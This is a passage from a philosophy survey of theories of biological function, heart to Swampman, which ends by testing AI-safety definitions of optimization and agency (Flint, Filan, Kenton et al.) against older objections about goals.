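Millikan imagines a living counterpart to the torpedo assembled by chance in a scrapyard. In her example, scattered molecules come together by chance to form an exact double of the reader. The double's heart would pump as well as the reader's, but on her account pumping would not be its function. Philosophers often call such a creature Swampman, after Donald Davidson's 1987 story of a double that appears in a swamp.

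Millikan accepts this result. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which can deceive people who use the word "gold" correctly. In the real world, anything as complicated as a heart has the right sort of history, so its present structure is an excellent sign of its function. But the structure doesn't give it that function, just as litmus paper turning red shows that a liquid is acidic but doesn't make it acidic.

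Her reply is convincing if a function has to explain why something is there, since the double's heart is not there because of anything hearts do. It is harder to accept for malfunction. If one of the double's heart valves began to leak, a doctor would diagnose the same fault as in anyone else, yet Millikan holds that no part of the double could be defective. She could say that the doctor is comparing the double with ordinary people, but the double would probably find that unsatisfying.

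The objection is more serious when philosophers use functions to explain thought. If a brain state represents a cat partly because of what selection favored, the double cannot think about cats. But in the argument that *What really lives in the swamp* sets out, it seems obvious that such a creature would see, plan and wonder. Someone could avoid denying that the double has thoughts by accepting the selection theory for hearts but not for thoughts. Millikan cannot do this, because her theory of thought is based on the selection theory.

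### What Harvey knew

William Harvey wrote in 1628 that circulating the blood was the "sole and only end" of the heart's movement. Several critics, including Boorse and Nagel, argued that since Harvey did not know about natural selection, selection could not be part of what "function" means. Wright's own formula avoids this objection because it leaves open why the heart's pumping explains its presence. For example, Harvey could have thought that God put hearts in animals to pump blood.

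Neander answers the objection by analyzing the concept that modern biologists use, which may differ from Harvey's. Millikan says she is giving a theoretical definition of function, as chemists did for water when they discovered that it is H₂O, and not analyzing a concept. On her account, Harvey could find the heart's function without knowing what made it a function.

Millikan's answer seems better, since Neander's depends on how biologists now use the word "function", and they use it in different ways. Garson points out that Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behavior, used "function" for a behavior's survival value, which he distinguished from its evolution. Anatomists often use the word for anything a structure can do. Many philosophers have concluded that "function" has several legitimate senses in biology, and that the selection theory explains the one that allows for malfunction.

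### Traits that lose or change their use

The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has a rudimentary cyst where its ancestors had eyes. Selection once favored those eyes for seeing, which partly explains why the cyst exists. If selection at any time in the past were enough to give a trait a function, the cyst would still have the function of seeing, and every one of the fish would have defective eyes. Biologists instead call the cyst a vestige, meaning that it no longer has that function.

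Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith answered that only recent selection counts. This also helps with traits that have changed their use. Bones may have first evolved to store minerals, and birds' enlarged feathers may have first helped them catch insects. Tugby uses such cases to argue that not all functions come from selection, because supporting the body and flying would still be functions of these traits. But a selection theorist can appeal to selection that happened after a trait's first use. If birds with feathers less suited to flight have since left fewer offspring, selection has favored feathers for flight, whatever they did originally.

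A use can also be too new for selection to have acted on it. The first bird to glide on its feathers would have benefited, but gliding would not yet have been the feathers' function. This seems acceptable because the benefit could not yet explain why any bird had feathers.

"Recent" needs a definition, since a thousand years is a long time for bacteria and a short one for elephants. Griffiths proposed a period long enough that, given the mutation rate and population size, one would expect a useless trait to have had the chance to shrink noticeably. Capraru questions why mutation rate and population size should matter to whether a trait has lost its function. A mutation that spreads through a whole population purely by chance takes, on average, about four times as many generations as there are breeding animals. That is 4,000 generations for 1,000 fish and 400,000 for 100,000 fish. Under Griffiths's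 definition, equally useless eyes could therefore keep their function a hundred times longer in the larger population.

Griffiths reasonably answers that a trait's past usefulness still explains why it is there if the trait has not had time to shrink. Once it has had time, something else must be keeping it. On this view, the fish's eyes might keep their function through thousands of generations of darkness, which is not absurd if they would still work in the light.

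Capraru prefers to say that a trait keeps a function as long as past performance of that function helps explain why the trait exists today, with nearer ancestors counting for more. This is less precise, and he grants that what is relevant to an explanation can depend on what the investigator wants to explain. Two biologists with different questions could then disagree about a wing's function without either being wrong, a result most selection theorists would want to avoid.

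### Usefulness without rivals

Selection requires variation, and useful traits do not always vary. Philip Kitcher imagined moths with a wing pattern that hides them from predators and that selection favored long ago. In his example, a few moths with even better camouflage appeared recently, but they all died for unrelated reasons, perhaps from insecticide sprayed where they lived. Selection has not maintained the old pattern recently, yet hiding the moths still seems to be its function. According to Capraru, Godfrey-Smith accepted that if such cases are common, many statements about function will be false.

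Buller finds this consequence unacceptable. He distinguishes a "strong" etiological theory, which requires selection over alternatives, from a "weak" one, which requires only that a trait is hereditary and helped the organism's ancestors survive or reproduce. Field studies have found selection for many features of body form but for strikingly few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones, probably because those vary less. If some step in making sperm has never varied, it has a function on the weak theory but not on the strong one, however essential it is.

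The weak theory still denies a function to the leak in Boorse's hose, because the leak is not hereditary. It would even give a function to the heart of the accidental double's child, since that heart would exist partly because the double's heart had pumped.

But on the weak theory, lucky accidents also seem to count as functions. Capraru imagines a pig whose ears look so eerie in the moonlight that they frighten off a wolf, and the pig survives to have descendants. The ears helped an ancestor and are hereditary, so on the weak theory scaring wolves would be a function of the descendants' ears. On the strong theory it would not be, because pigs with such ears did not do better than other pigs by scaring wolves.

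### Selection without reproduction

Garson thinks the usual selection theory is too narrow in another way, because it covers only things that reproduce or are copied. Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do. Garson therefore defines a function as an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction or differential retention in a population. An infant who finds that a piercing cry brings its father faster than a softer one will come to use the piercing cry more. Attracting the father is then a function of that cry, though evolution may never have favored it.

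This extension fits what Perry wrote about learning and the way Ashby's homeostat kept whichever random connections worked. It also clarifies the case of the rats that kept pressing a lever after they no longer wanted the food. They had learned to press because pressing brought food, so on Garson's theory getting food was still the function of pressing, even though it was no longer the rats' goal.

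Critics object that the theory counts too many effects as functions. Soft rocks on a beach wear away while hard ones remain because of their hardness, yet nobody thinks resisting erosion is the function of hardness. Garson uses the phrase "in a population" to exclude such cases, so the exclusion depends on what counts as a population. If it is a group whose members compete, so that one lasts at another's expense, beach rocks could still qualify, because hard pebbles grind down soft ones in heavy surf.

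A variation on Boorse's example is harder still. Suppose a laboratory has twenty leaking hoses and one repairman, who seals the harmless leaks but passes out whenever he approaches a noxious one. After a week, only the noxious leaks remain, because they knock him out. In a sense they even compete for his attention, since the time he spends on one leak leaves less for the others. If these leaks form a population, then on the view that a trait's function is the effect it was selected for, their function is to knock out repairmen.

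### Adding a goal

Capraru concludes that the extra condition should be about goals, not reproduction or selection. He borrows the cyberneticians' idea of a goal state but calls it a "homestate", because he does not think such a state is a purpose by itself. On his account, a thing has the function of causing an effect when the explanation of the thing's origin makes it normal for the thing to cause that effect and for the effect to contribute to a homestate of whatever produced the thing.

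Kitcher's moths are no longer a problem, because their camouflage contributes to survival, a homestate of moths, whether or not there were rival patterns. The noxious leaks have no function, because they do not serve a homestate of anything that produced them. The account also covers artifacts without a separate clause. A pen exists because its makers intended it to write and thereby serve their own ends, such as earning a living. Capraru deals with the eerie ears separately, arguing that one lucky escape causes later pigs to exist but does little to explain why they have ears.

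The selection theory had avoided the question of which systems have goals, but this brings it back. Capraru excludes candle flames and marbles by requiring, as Perry did, that the system itself adjust to disturbances. The star that regulates its own fusion meets that requirement. Its fusion continues at the present rate partly because earlier fusion kept the core from contracting. If producing this fusion counts as the star's own activity, then keeping the core from contracting is a function of fusion in the same sense that pumping blood is a function of the heart.

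## Can function be defined without history?

According to the selection theory, pumping is not the function of the accidental double's heart, even if it pumps well. Many philosophers dislike this result and have tried to define function by what a part does, or tends to do, in the system that now contains it. Their definitions differ mainly in what the part must contribute to. The part may have to contribute to whichever capacity of the system someone wants to explain, to the system's goals or survival, or to maintaining a system that in turn maintains the part.

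### Contributing to a capacity

Cummins thought that a heart's function helps explain what the circulatory system can do, not why the heart is there. On his causal-role account, the function of a part *x* in a system *s* is to do *F*, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to do *C*, when two conditions hold:

- *x* is able to do *F* in *s*.
- *A* adequately explains how *s* can do *C*, partly by appealing to *x*'s ability to do *F*.

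For example, the circulatory system can carry food and oxygen around the body. Physiologists explain this ability by breaking it down into simpler ones, such as the vessels' ability to conduct blood and the heart's ability to pump it. Relative to that explanation, the heart's function is to pump. Cummins compared this kind of explanation to that of an assembly line, where a worker's function is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product.

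Cummins's account suits anatomists, who often explain how a body does something without asking how that benefits the organism. Suppose pigeons lived where food was plentiful and nothing hunted them, so that flying only wasted energy. Cummins thought enabling flight would still be a function of their wings. This seems right, since the pigeons would still fly and biologists would still want to know how.

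The usual objection is that far too many things would then have functions. Millikan pointed out in 1989 that making rain would be a function of clouds, relative to an explanation of the water cycle. Pressing on an artery would be a function of a tumor, relative to an explanation of how the disease kills. Cummins himself raised a similar case, in which each part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and the heart's ability to beat at different rates explains how the whole system can throb at different tempos.

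Cummins replied that some analyses are hardly worth giving. An analysis is more interesting if the parts' abilities are much simpler than the capacity it explains and different in kind from it, and if the parts are organized in a complex way. An explanation of how a machine solves logic problems by storing ones and zeros does well by these standards. The explanation of circulatory noise does badly, because it only adds sounds together to make a sound. He accepted that it would then be a matter of degree whether talk of functions is appropriate.

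This deals with the noise, and perhaps with the clouds, but not with tumors. A cancer spreads when cells break away from a tumor, travel through the blood and get new vessels to grow where they settle. These abilities are much simpler than the capacity to kill a person, and their organization is complex, so the explanation is interesting by Cummins's standards. He could accept that parts of a tumor have functions, since cancer researchers do ask what function a gene has in a tumor's growth. But his account cannot then explain why the tumor is a disorder and the heart is not. It also has trouble with heart failure, because Cummins required a part to be able to do whatever its function is, leaving aside what designers intend. A heart that can no longer pump has therefore lost its function instead of failing to perform it.

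Bigelow and Pargetter (1987), in *Functions*, complained that on this kind of view a kidney has one function for an anatomist and another for a chef. They thought biological structures would have had their functions even if nobody had ever been interested in them. The complaint is partly unfair, because although people choose which capacity to explain, their choice doesn't determine whether the kidneys help the body get rid of waste.

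### Contributing to goals or survival

Christopher Boorse, who devised the leaking hose example, limited the relevant capacities to goals. In Boorse's 1976 account, as Tugby describes it, a part performs a function when what it is doing contributes causally to a goal of a goal-directed system. If survival is one of the body's goals, pumping is a function of the heart, but pressing on an artery is not a function of a tumor.

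Boorse distinguished performing a function from having one. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs a function for the soldier carrying it, but stopping bullets is not what pocketbooks are for. In biology, he defined a part's normal functions as the contributions to survival and reproduction that are statistically typical of parts of its type in organisms of the same species, sex and age group. This definition allows for malfunction without mentioning selection. Neither a badly diseased heart nor a wooden spoon can pump blood properly, but only the heart counts as malfunctioning, because hearts usually pump blood properly and spoons don't.

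What is typical can change, though. If an epidemic damaged most people's hearts, weak pumping would become typical and so, apparently, normal. Boorse replied that the comparison should cover a longer period. If the whole Earth went dark for two days, seeing would still be a normal function of the human eye. According to Tugby, Boorse seems to have had in mind a period between two lifetimes and a thousand years. His account therefore needs some history, but only a record of what hearts have usually done.

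Boorse's account also needs a theory of goals, and he relied on the cybernetic tradition for one. If that tradition cannot explain why a marble in a bowl has no goal, Boorse cannot explain why returning the marble to the bottom is not a function of the bowl's sides. On this account, clouds may also have functions after all, since Tugby, who defends Boorse's approach, thinks the water cycle might well be goal-directed. Even clear cases of goal-directedness can involve several goals at once. Eating insects helps a bird, its species and its genes to survive, and may keep the insect population steady. Boorse allowed a function relative to each of these goals.

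Bigelow and Pargetter avoided a general theory of goals by specifying survival as the outcome. On their account, a part has a biological function when it gives a creature a propensity that improves the creature's chances of survival in its natural habitat. A propensity is a tendency that may never take effect, so a bee's sting has a function although most bees never use it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping makes an animal much more likely to survive in its natural habitat.

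On Bigelow and Pargetter's account, hearts would have functions even in a world that came into being by chance five minutes ago. A useful new trait would also have a function from its first appearance. They thought this an advantage, because biologists could then cite the function to explain why the trait spread. But a selection theorist can say that the trait spread because of what it did, which seems to explain just as much.

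Heart sounds are a problem for Bigelow and Pargetter because doctors now use them to save lives, which seems to give the sounds a function under their theory. Bigelow and Pargetter replied that the sounds are an unavoidable by-product of pumping. Hearts would thump whether or not doctors listened, so the thumping does not persist because it helps patients survive. They suggested that a careful version of their theory might exclude such automatic contributions. This exclusion is plausible, but it brings back Wright's idea that a function must help explain why the trait is there.

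Survival is also too narrow. Spawning kills many salmon, so a salmon's ovaries have a function only if the definition also mentions reproduction. Cummins had already objected that definitions of this kind specify which effects biologists call functions without explaining what makes those effects functions. Answering that survival and reproduction are an organism's goals would again require a theory of goals.

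### Contributing to what maintains the part

Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, looked for the standard in the way an organism keeps itself going. On their account, a type of trait has a function in a system if and only if:

- The trait helps maintain the system's organization.
- That organization produces and maintains the trait.
- The system is "differentiated", meaning that it produces distinct structures that help maintain it in different ways.

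The heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping supplies the body with nutrients and helps keep body temperature stable. The body in turn builds and feeds the heart, along with lungs, a liver and other organs that do different work. So a heart is there partly because it pumps, as Wright said, but this is true of each heart during its own lifetime, since its muscle would soon die for lack of blood if it stopped pumping. Mossio and colleagues use the same fact to explain why a heart is *supposed* to pump: if it did not, the organization it depends on would cease to exist.

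A candle flame also maintains itself by keeping the temperature high enough for burning, vaporizing wax, and creating air currents that bring in oxygen and carry off combustion products. But Mossio and colleagues deny that its parts have functions, because its chemical reactions together generate just one structure, the flame. A living cell, by contrast, makes a membrane that keeps its chemicals concentrated and DNA that serves as a template for its proteins.

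The contrast is not so sharp, because a flame also produces a pool of melted wax and a rising draft, which are in different places and do different things. The water cycle raises a similar problem, since clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill seas and seas produce clouds. Defenders of the organizational account can reply that clouds, rivers and seas are the same water in successive forms, whereas a heart directs the flow of blood without turning into blood. This reply also applies to the wax, which is fuel on its way to the flame. It applies less clearly to the draft, which directs oxygen to the flame, and the answer may depend on how one divides a flame into parts.

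The account handles spare organs better. Cummins had cited his own left kidney as a counterexample to Nagel, since his body could manage without it. Mossio and colleagues answer that an organism can maintain itself under more than one "regime". In a body with two kidneys, the left one contributes to the present regime, and if a surgeon removes it, the body shifts to another. A part can therefore have a function without being indispensable.

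Reproductive traits are harder for the organizational theory to explain. A salmon's ovaries do nothing to keep that salmon alive, so they seem to fail the first condition. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, replied that the organization can extend over generations. Ovaries help maintain a line of salmon, and that line keeps producing ovaries. This correctly gives ovaries a function, but it brings the theory close to Buller's weak etiological theory, which requires only that a hereditary trait helped ancestors. The main difference is that the organizational theory also requires the trait to keep contributing.

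Artifacts fit less well. A pacemaker helps to maintain a patient's body, but the body neither produced it nor maintains it, so it fails the second condition even though it does part of the heart's work. Mossio and colleagues hoped to cover artifacts later. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, accept that an artifact gets its purpose from its designer or user. That is sensible, but it means "function" has at least two explanations.

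Malfunction is a further difficulty, because a heart that has stopped contributes nothing. Mossio and colleagues define functions for types of trait, so they can say that hearts of this type contribute even if this one does not. Barandiaran and Rama instead judge a heart by what the other organs need. The liver, lungs and veins depend on the heart pumping at a certain rate, which varies with what the rest of the body is doing. A heart that pumps at half that rate still contributes, but not enough. This works well for a weak heart, but less well for an organ that the body has learned to do without. Someone blind from birth may rely entirely on touch and hearing, so that nothing else in the body depends on working eyes. To call those eyes defective, one has to compare them with other people's eyes, as Boorse does, or with those of the person's ancestors.

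### From organs to habits

Barandiaran and Rama extend the organizational account to behavior. They compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. Acting on a habit strengthens the nerve connections and muscles behind it, so the habit helps maintain itself. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. But in a web of habits, each can help or harm the others, and these effects set a standard for each habit, much as a body sets one for its organs.

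Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as an attractor, a state toward which a system tends. By this definition alone, an agent could never fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal. They therefore add that reaching a goal must change what the agent does next, and that missing it must also have consequences, such as trying another method or turning to something else. Goals also form hierarchies. For example, a guest who wants ginger ale in a particular glass needs both the drink and the glass, but can get the drink from a café if there is none in the refrigerator.

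Their main example is the "A-not-B error", which the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a short delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. The error becomes more likely the more often the experimenter has hidden the toy at A. Infants do better if they search standing up instead of sitting, and they do not reliably make the error in versions of the task that require only looking. These results suggest that the cause is not simply a false belief about where the toy is.

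Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the error is a failure of coordination, in which the infant looks toward B while the habit built up in earlier trials pulls the reach toward A. This may describe the cause well, but it does not show which movement was wrong, since each conflicts equally with the other. The reach is the mistake only because the infant wants the toy. If the infant's goal were to repeat a familiar movement, reaching for A would succeed and would also maintain the habit.

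The best evidence that the infant does want the toy is its behavior after a failed search. Infants look at other people more after failing, which suggests that they expected a different result. Barandiaran and Rama were surprised to find little published evidence on whether infants then search at B, although psychologists told them that some do. If most infants did, that would be much better evidence of the goal than the first reach is.

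### Do functions depend on goals?

Tugby argues that all functions depend on goals. He thinks the selection theory is too narrow, because some useful traits lack the right history, and the causal-role account is too broad, because it would give mist the function of making rainbows. Requiring a function to contribute to a goal avoids both faults. He thinks this requirement can also accommodate the other theories. Selected functions are effects that contributed to survival in the past, and Mossio and colleagues themselves identify a system's goals with the stable states in which it can continue to exist.

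Tugby criticizes Nagel's definition of goals and proposes that goals rest on powers, which he takes to be real properties directed at outcomes that may never occur. Salt has the power to dissolve even if it stays dry forever. Scheffler's trapped dog could likewise be trying to get out although it never does. The proposal allows for goals that are never reached, but salt is not trying to dissolve, so having a power is not enough for having a goal. Tugby adds that the system must have a suitably complex organization. The proposal then needs an account of which kinds of organization are suitable, which is close to the question Nagel was trying to answer. The failure of past definitions is some evidence that goals cannot be reduced to anything else, but someone may still find a better definition.

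His argument that functions depend on goals also assumes that one definition should cover every function. Pluralists reject this assumption. Garson distinguishes two questions that biologists ask about a trait, why it is there and what it does, and each seems to call for its own concept. Millikan, despite her objections to Cummins, later treated both "proper functions" and what she called "Cummins functions" as useful in biology. All the accounts agree that hearts are for pumping, but they disagree about less ordinary cases:

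| Is this a function? | Past selection | Causal role | Survival propensity | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gliding, for the feathers of the first bird to glide | Not yet | Yes, in explaining how it glides | Yes, if gliding improves its chances | Yes, if gliding helps keep it alive |
| Pumping, for the accidental double's heart | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the body need only maintain the heart |
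| Making eggs, for a salmon's ovaries | Yes | Yes | Only if offspring count | Only if the organization spans generations |
| Making rain, for clouds | No | Yes, in explaining the water cycle | No | Disputed |

Neander (2017) argued that it is too simple to say that evolutionary biologists define function by past selection and physiologists define it by causal role. In her view, physiologists and neuroscientists use both a minimal notion of function and a notion of normal function, and neither is the one Cummins defined. Textbook accounts of the heart give her some support, since they describe how a healthy heart works. But a textbook writer can usually identify healthy hearts without deciding whether selection, statistics or the needs of the body make them normal.

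Pluralism still seems more plausible than Tugby's claim that every function depends on a goal. An anatomist can explain how a pigeon's wing bones and muscles make flight possible without first identifying a goal of the pigeon or anything else. Boorse's functions do depend on goals, and the organizational account's may too. Pluralism also makes the double's leaking heart valve less puzzling. A doctor can be right that the valve is failing to do what the rest of the double's body needs, and Millikan can also be right that the valve has no function from selection to fail at.

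## Which old objections apply to modern definitions of optimization?

Boorse's account of function needs a definition of goals, and he took his from the cyberneticians. Researchers who worry about what advanced AI systems might pursue need a definition too, and one of theirs closely resembles Braithwaite's and Nagel's. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defined an "optimizing system" by three conditions:

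- The system has a set of target configurations and a larger set of configurations, its basin of attraction.
- From anywhere in the basin, it tends to evolve toward one of the target configurations.
- It keeps tending toward the same target set when something perturbs it on the way.

A configuration is an arrangement of the whole physical system, including whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

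Flint's first example is a computer program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with the estimate *x* = 1 and repeatedly changes *x* by a small amount in the direction that reduces (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x* is the root. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next step starts from the new number, and the program still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone interfered with them like this.

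The program's basin is smaller than Flint supposed. He took it to include every number the computer can represent, but an estimate of −1 leads to −1.414, the other square root of 2. An estimate of 30 leads to −77.76, then to about 1,800, and then even further away, because the steps are too large for such an error, as they were in the machine whose corrections were 2.2 times its errors. The program finds 1.414 from any estimate between about 0.001 and 15. This is enough for Flint, who expects every basin to have a limit and says that a system "dies" when it goes beyond it.

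### Old ideas under new names

The target set is what earlier theorists called the goal state. A system with a large basin has plasticity, because it reaches the target from many starting points, and a system that recovers from perturbations has persistence. Braithwaite listed the circumstances under which a rat would reach its food, such as which doors were shut. Flint would treat the rat, the doors and the food as one system, so which doors were shut would be part of its configuration.

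A review published with Flint's essay argues that the third condition is redundant, because if a perturbation leaves the system inside its basin, the second condition already implies that the system will move toward the target. Plasticity and persistence nearly coincided in the blood-water system for the same reason. The argument holds for a single perturbation but can fail for repeated ones. Suppose the target is 0, and a quantity *x* halves every second from anywhere between −10 and 10, but 4 is added to it after each halving. It settles at 8, so the perturbations keep *x* away from the target without ever taking it out of the basin.

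Flint compares his definition with other work on AI and with the mathematics of dynamical systems, meaning systems whose states change over time. He cites none of the cyberneticians or philosophers of purpose, so he may have reached their ideas independently. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, by the cyberneticians' successors, describes goals as states that control systems "try to achieve and maintain, in spite of obstacles or perturbations". Flint's definition uses similar language but does not mention trying.

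Francis Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, reviews older definitions based on plasticity, persistence, negative feedback, concerted action and "equifinality", which means reaching the same end from different beginnings. He argues that defining a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor" explains them all. An attractor is roughly what Flint calls a target set, and a state is far from equilibrium if it needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to last. Heylighen thinks such attractors tend to arise spontaneously in complex networks of chemical reactions, as self-maintaining organizations. He offers these as a model of the first goal-directed systems and of the origin of life, which brings his account of goals close to the organizational account of function.

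### What Flint left out

Without the repeated pushes, the quantity *x* easily meets Flint's definition. Let the target set be all values between −0.1 and 0.1, which is 1% of the width of the basin. *x* reaches this set from 10 in seven seconds. If someone moves it to −6 along the way, it reaches the set six seconds later.

A system with a single variable, *x*, that halves at each step does not meet Sommerhoff's definition, which requires a common cause to match a response to a separate environmental condition. Even if we treat the present value of *x* as the environmental condition and its next change as the response, the rule fixes that change at exactly minus half the value. A mismatch is impossible, as with the two ends of a seesaw, so the match needs no explanation.

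Some systems that follow this equation do meet Sommerhoff's definition. One example is a machine that measures its distance from a mark and uses a motor to halve that distance every second. A push displaces the machine and, through the sensor, makes the motor run. The displacement and the motor's movement are still independent in Sommerhoff's sense, because any combination of the two could occur if someone disconnected the motor from the sensor. Flint's definition does not distinguish this machine from a cooling cup of coffee, because it depends only on where the whole system goes.

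Flint deliberately dropped the division between response and environment. A tree cut down at the base can sprout a new trunk and grow back, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask which part of the tree does the optimizing. He instead treats "duality", the extent to which one can separate an engine of optimization from its object, as one of three ways in which optimizing systems differ. A robot moving a vase has high duality, while a tree has almost none. The other two differences are in robustness and "retargetability", how easily a tiny change could give the system a different target.

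Flint's definition requires more than Sommerhoff's in one respect. A well-aimed gun can hit a target at any bearing, but it will miss if the target swerves after the shot. Similarly, a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step has no intermediate estimate that it could lose and then recover. Flint could count both as robust to changes made before they start, but the systems in his examples recover from changes made during the process.

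### Marbles and billiard balls

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, but a weak one. A robot whose goal was to get the ball to the bottom would get it there even if someone put a barrier in the way. He sees a continuous range between the two cases.

The range is hard to turn into a ranking. Flint notes that adding the robot also creates new ways to fail, since changing a single bit in its memory might disable it or make it push the ball uphill. Flint proposes measuring robustness by how many dimensions a system can be perturbed along and how large a perturbation it can absorb. But the number of dimensions, like the number of a rat's starting places, depends on how finely someone describes the system.

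The definition also includes more than Flint intended. He says moving billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. But he treats velocity as part of the configuration when he discusses the ball in the valley. If velocity also counts on the billiard table, the table is an optimizing system whose target is the set of configurations in which every ball is still. These are a tiny fraction of all the configurations, and the balls reach one of them despite the nudge.

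Including simple attractors is harmless if the aim is only to describe convergence. *Defining optimization* calls them "boring optimization", on the grounds that optimization interests people when it is unusual, surprising or impressive, but whether something is boring depends on the observer.

Including them matters more if the aim is to identify what is dangerous about AI. The reviewer of Flint's essay objected that "optimization risks" would then include runaway global warming, which needs very different solutions. The reviewer proposed that an agent must also learn, so that it can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. This requirement excludes both the ball and an ordinary thermostat.

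Retargetability seems to separate the ball from the robot better, but it doesn't exclude every system that lacks a purpose. A small change to the robot's memory can make it take a vase to a different place, just as a person in Powers's experiments could decide to hold the bar of light slightly above the mark. No microscopic change to a ball would make it roll somewhere else. But a steel pendulum can hang above two electromagnets, with a switch that determines which one is on. Flipping the switch changes where the pendulum comes to rest, even though the pendulum isn't trying to reach either place.

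Heylighen's definition excludes a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which needs no energy to stay there, but not a star or a candle flame, which stay in a steady state only while they burn fuel. It may also exclude some real goals. A finished house is the goal of its builders, but it does not need a constant supply of energy to remain standing.

Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, add that the system must choose its direction, or appear to, so they do not count a leaf blown about by the wind as goal-directed. This seems right, but the test requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. The wind is outside the leaf, and one could equally say that gravity and the valley are outside the ball. Flint includes the valley in the system, so for him nothing outside the system pushes the ball to the bottom.

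### Goals that are missing or impossible

In another of Flint's examples, builders work in a sealed chamber with materials, food and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put it back the next day. The house does not exist yet, so it cannot send them signals, but Flint's definition does not require any. The definition therefore avoids the problem of the missing goal-object when the object does not exist *yet*.

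The definition also allows for occasional failure. If a fire destroys the materials, the system has left its basin, but the house was still its target because the builders would have finished it from many other configurations. Braithwaite dealt with failure in the same way.

Suppose the blueprint shows a staircase that climbs all the way round a tower and ends at its own foot. The builders might tear down their work and start again for years, but no arrangement of wood matches the blueprint, so the set of target configurations is empty. If every such team eventually gave up and built an ordinary staircase, the ordinary staircase would be the target, because the blueprint has no special role in the definition even though it is in the chamber throughout.

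The alchemists and their laboratories also did not form an optimizing system with the philosopher's stone as its target, because nothing they could do would have led to it. Flint could accept this, since he leaves open whether optimization requires intentions. But his definition would then leave out an aim that a powerful system could not achieve, even if the system used up a great deal of material in trying.

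Constant failure also remains a problem for definitions that take a system's target to be whatever it converges on. If a gun always misses by 5 degrees, these definitions would count the point 5 degrees off as its target.

### Too many targets

*Defining optimization* mentions a simple version of the multiple-goal problem, in which someone argues that a system was optimizing for whatever it ended up doing. Flint's definition blocks this version. The precise position in which the billiard balls stop is not a target, because nudging one of them would have made them stop elsewhere.

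But a system with one target set also has many others. If *x* ends up between −0.1 and 0.1, it also ends up between −1 and 1, and between −1 and 5. These sets are all smaller than the basin, so they all qualify as target sets.

Choosing the smallest target set doesn't help much. When the builders finish, there is a house in the chamber, sawdust on the floor and less food in the store. Every configuration they reach has all three features, and so does every configuration in the smallest target set. Buller needed facts about causes to separate the warmth of polar bears' coats from their weight. Flint's definition doesn't include what causes the builders to act as they do, so it cannot distinguish the house from the sawdust.

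### Bottle caps and livers

Some definitions count a system as optimizing for a goal if the world scores higher on that goal than it would without the system or with the system's parts scrambled. The AI researcher Daniel Filan argued against these definitions with two counterexamples, which Flint discusses. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, and far more water would escape without it, but the cap isn't optimizing for anything. A man whose liver stopped working would soon earn less, but his liver isn't optimizing for his income.

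Flint replies that the capped bottle is not an optimizing system. The basin and the target set are both the set of configurations in which the water is inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. If a water molecule did get out, nothing would bring it back.

This works for the target Filan had in mind but not for others. Shaking the capped bottle splashes water all over the inside, but the water always collects at the bottom again. The bottle is therefore a weak optimizing system for having water at the bottom, much like the ball in the valley.

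In the liver example, Flint says that the whole system, the man and the economy around him, is optimizing for a high bank balance. He thinks asking whether the liver is "the optimizer" makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

Filan's two examples, the bottle cap and the liver, have functions but no goals. The manufacturer made the cap to keep water in, and livers spread because of what they did for their owners' bodies. Removing a part and seeing what gets worse can show what the part contributes, as in Cummins's causal-role account, but a part can contribute to a goal without having one. Flint avoids confusing contributing to a goal with having one by refusing to attribute optimization to parts. But people who worry about a robot often want to know whether the robot, and not the room it is in, is pursuing something.

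Filan later found counterexamples of the opposite kind. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he borrowed a form of thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a person chooses to do something but would have ended up doing it anyway. For example, suppose a room has two thermostats, and the second turns on only if the first fails. Removing the first makes no difference to the temperature, so by the test the first is not optimizing for warmth, even though it alone is keeping the room warm. Cummins's example of the left kidney raised the same problem for Nagel's account.

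| Objection | Does it apply to Flint's definition? | Cost of his position |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium systems | Yes, but Flint accepts the ball in the valley as a weak case | The definition does not separate control from settling |
| Missing goal-object | Not if the goal could still come to exist, because the target need not send signals | A target must be something the system could reach |
| Impossible goals | Yes, because the target set or its basin is empty | Alchemists are not optimizing for the philosopher's stone |
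| Failed goals | Not to occasional failures, but it does apply to constant ones | A constant mistake becomes the target |
| Multiple goals | Yes, because many sets qualify, and they may include by-products | Someone has to choose the target |
| Function without optimization | No, because Flint considers only whole systems | The definition does not identify which part pursues the target |

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

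In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) require more than convergence. They define agents as systems that would adapt their way of acting if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They list Ashby's and Wiener's cybernetics among earlier accounts of agents and say their own account could be read as an alternative to cybernetics or an elaboration of it.

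In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

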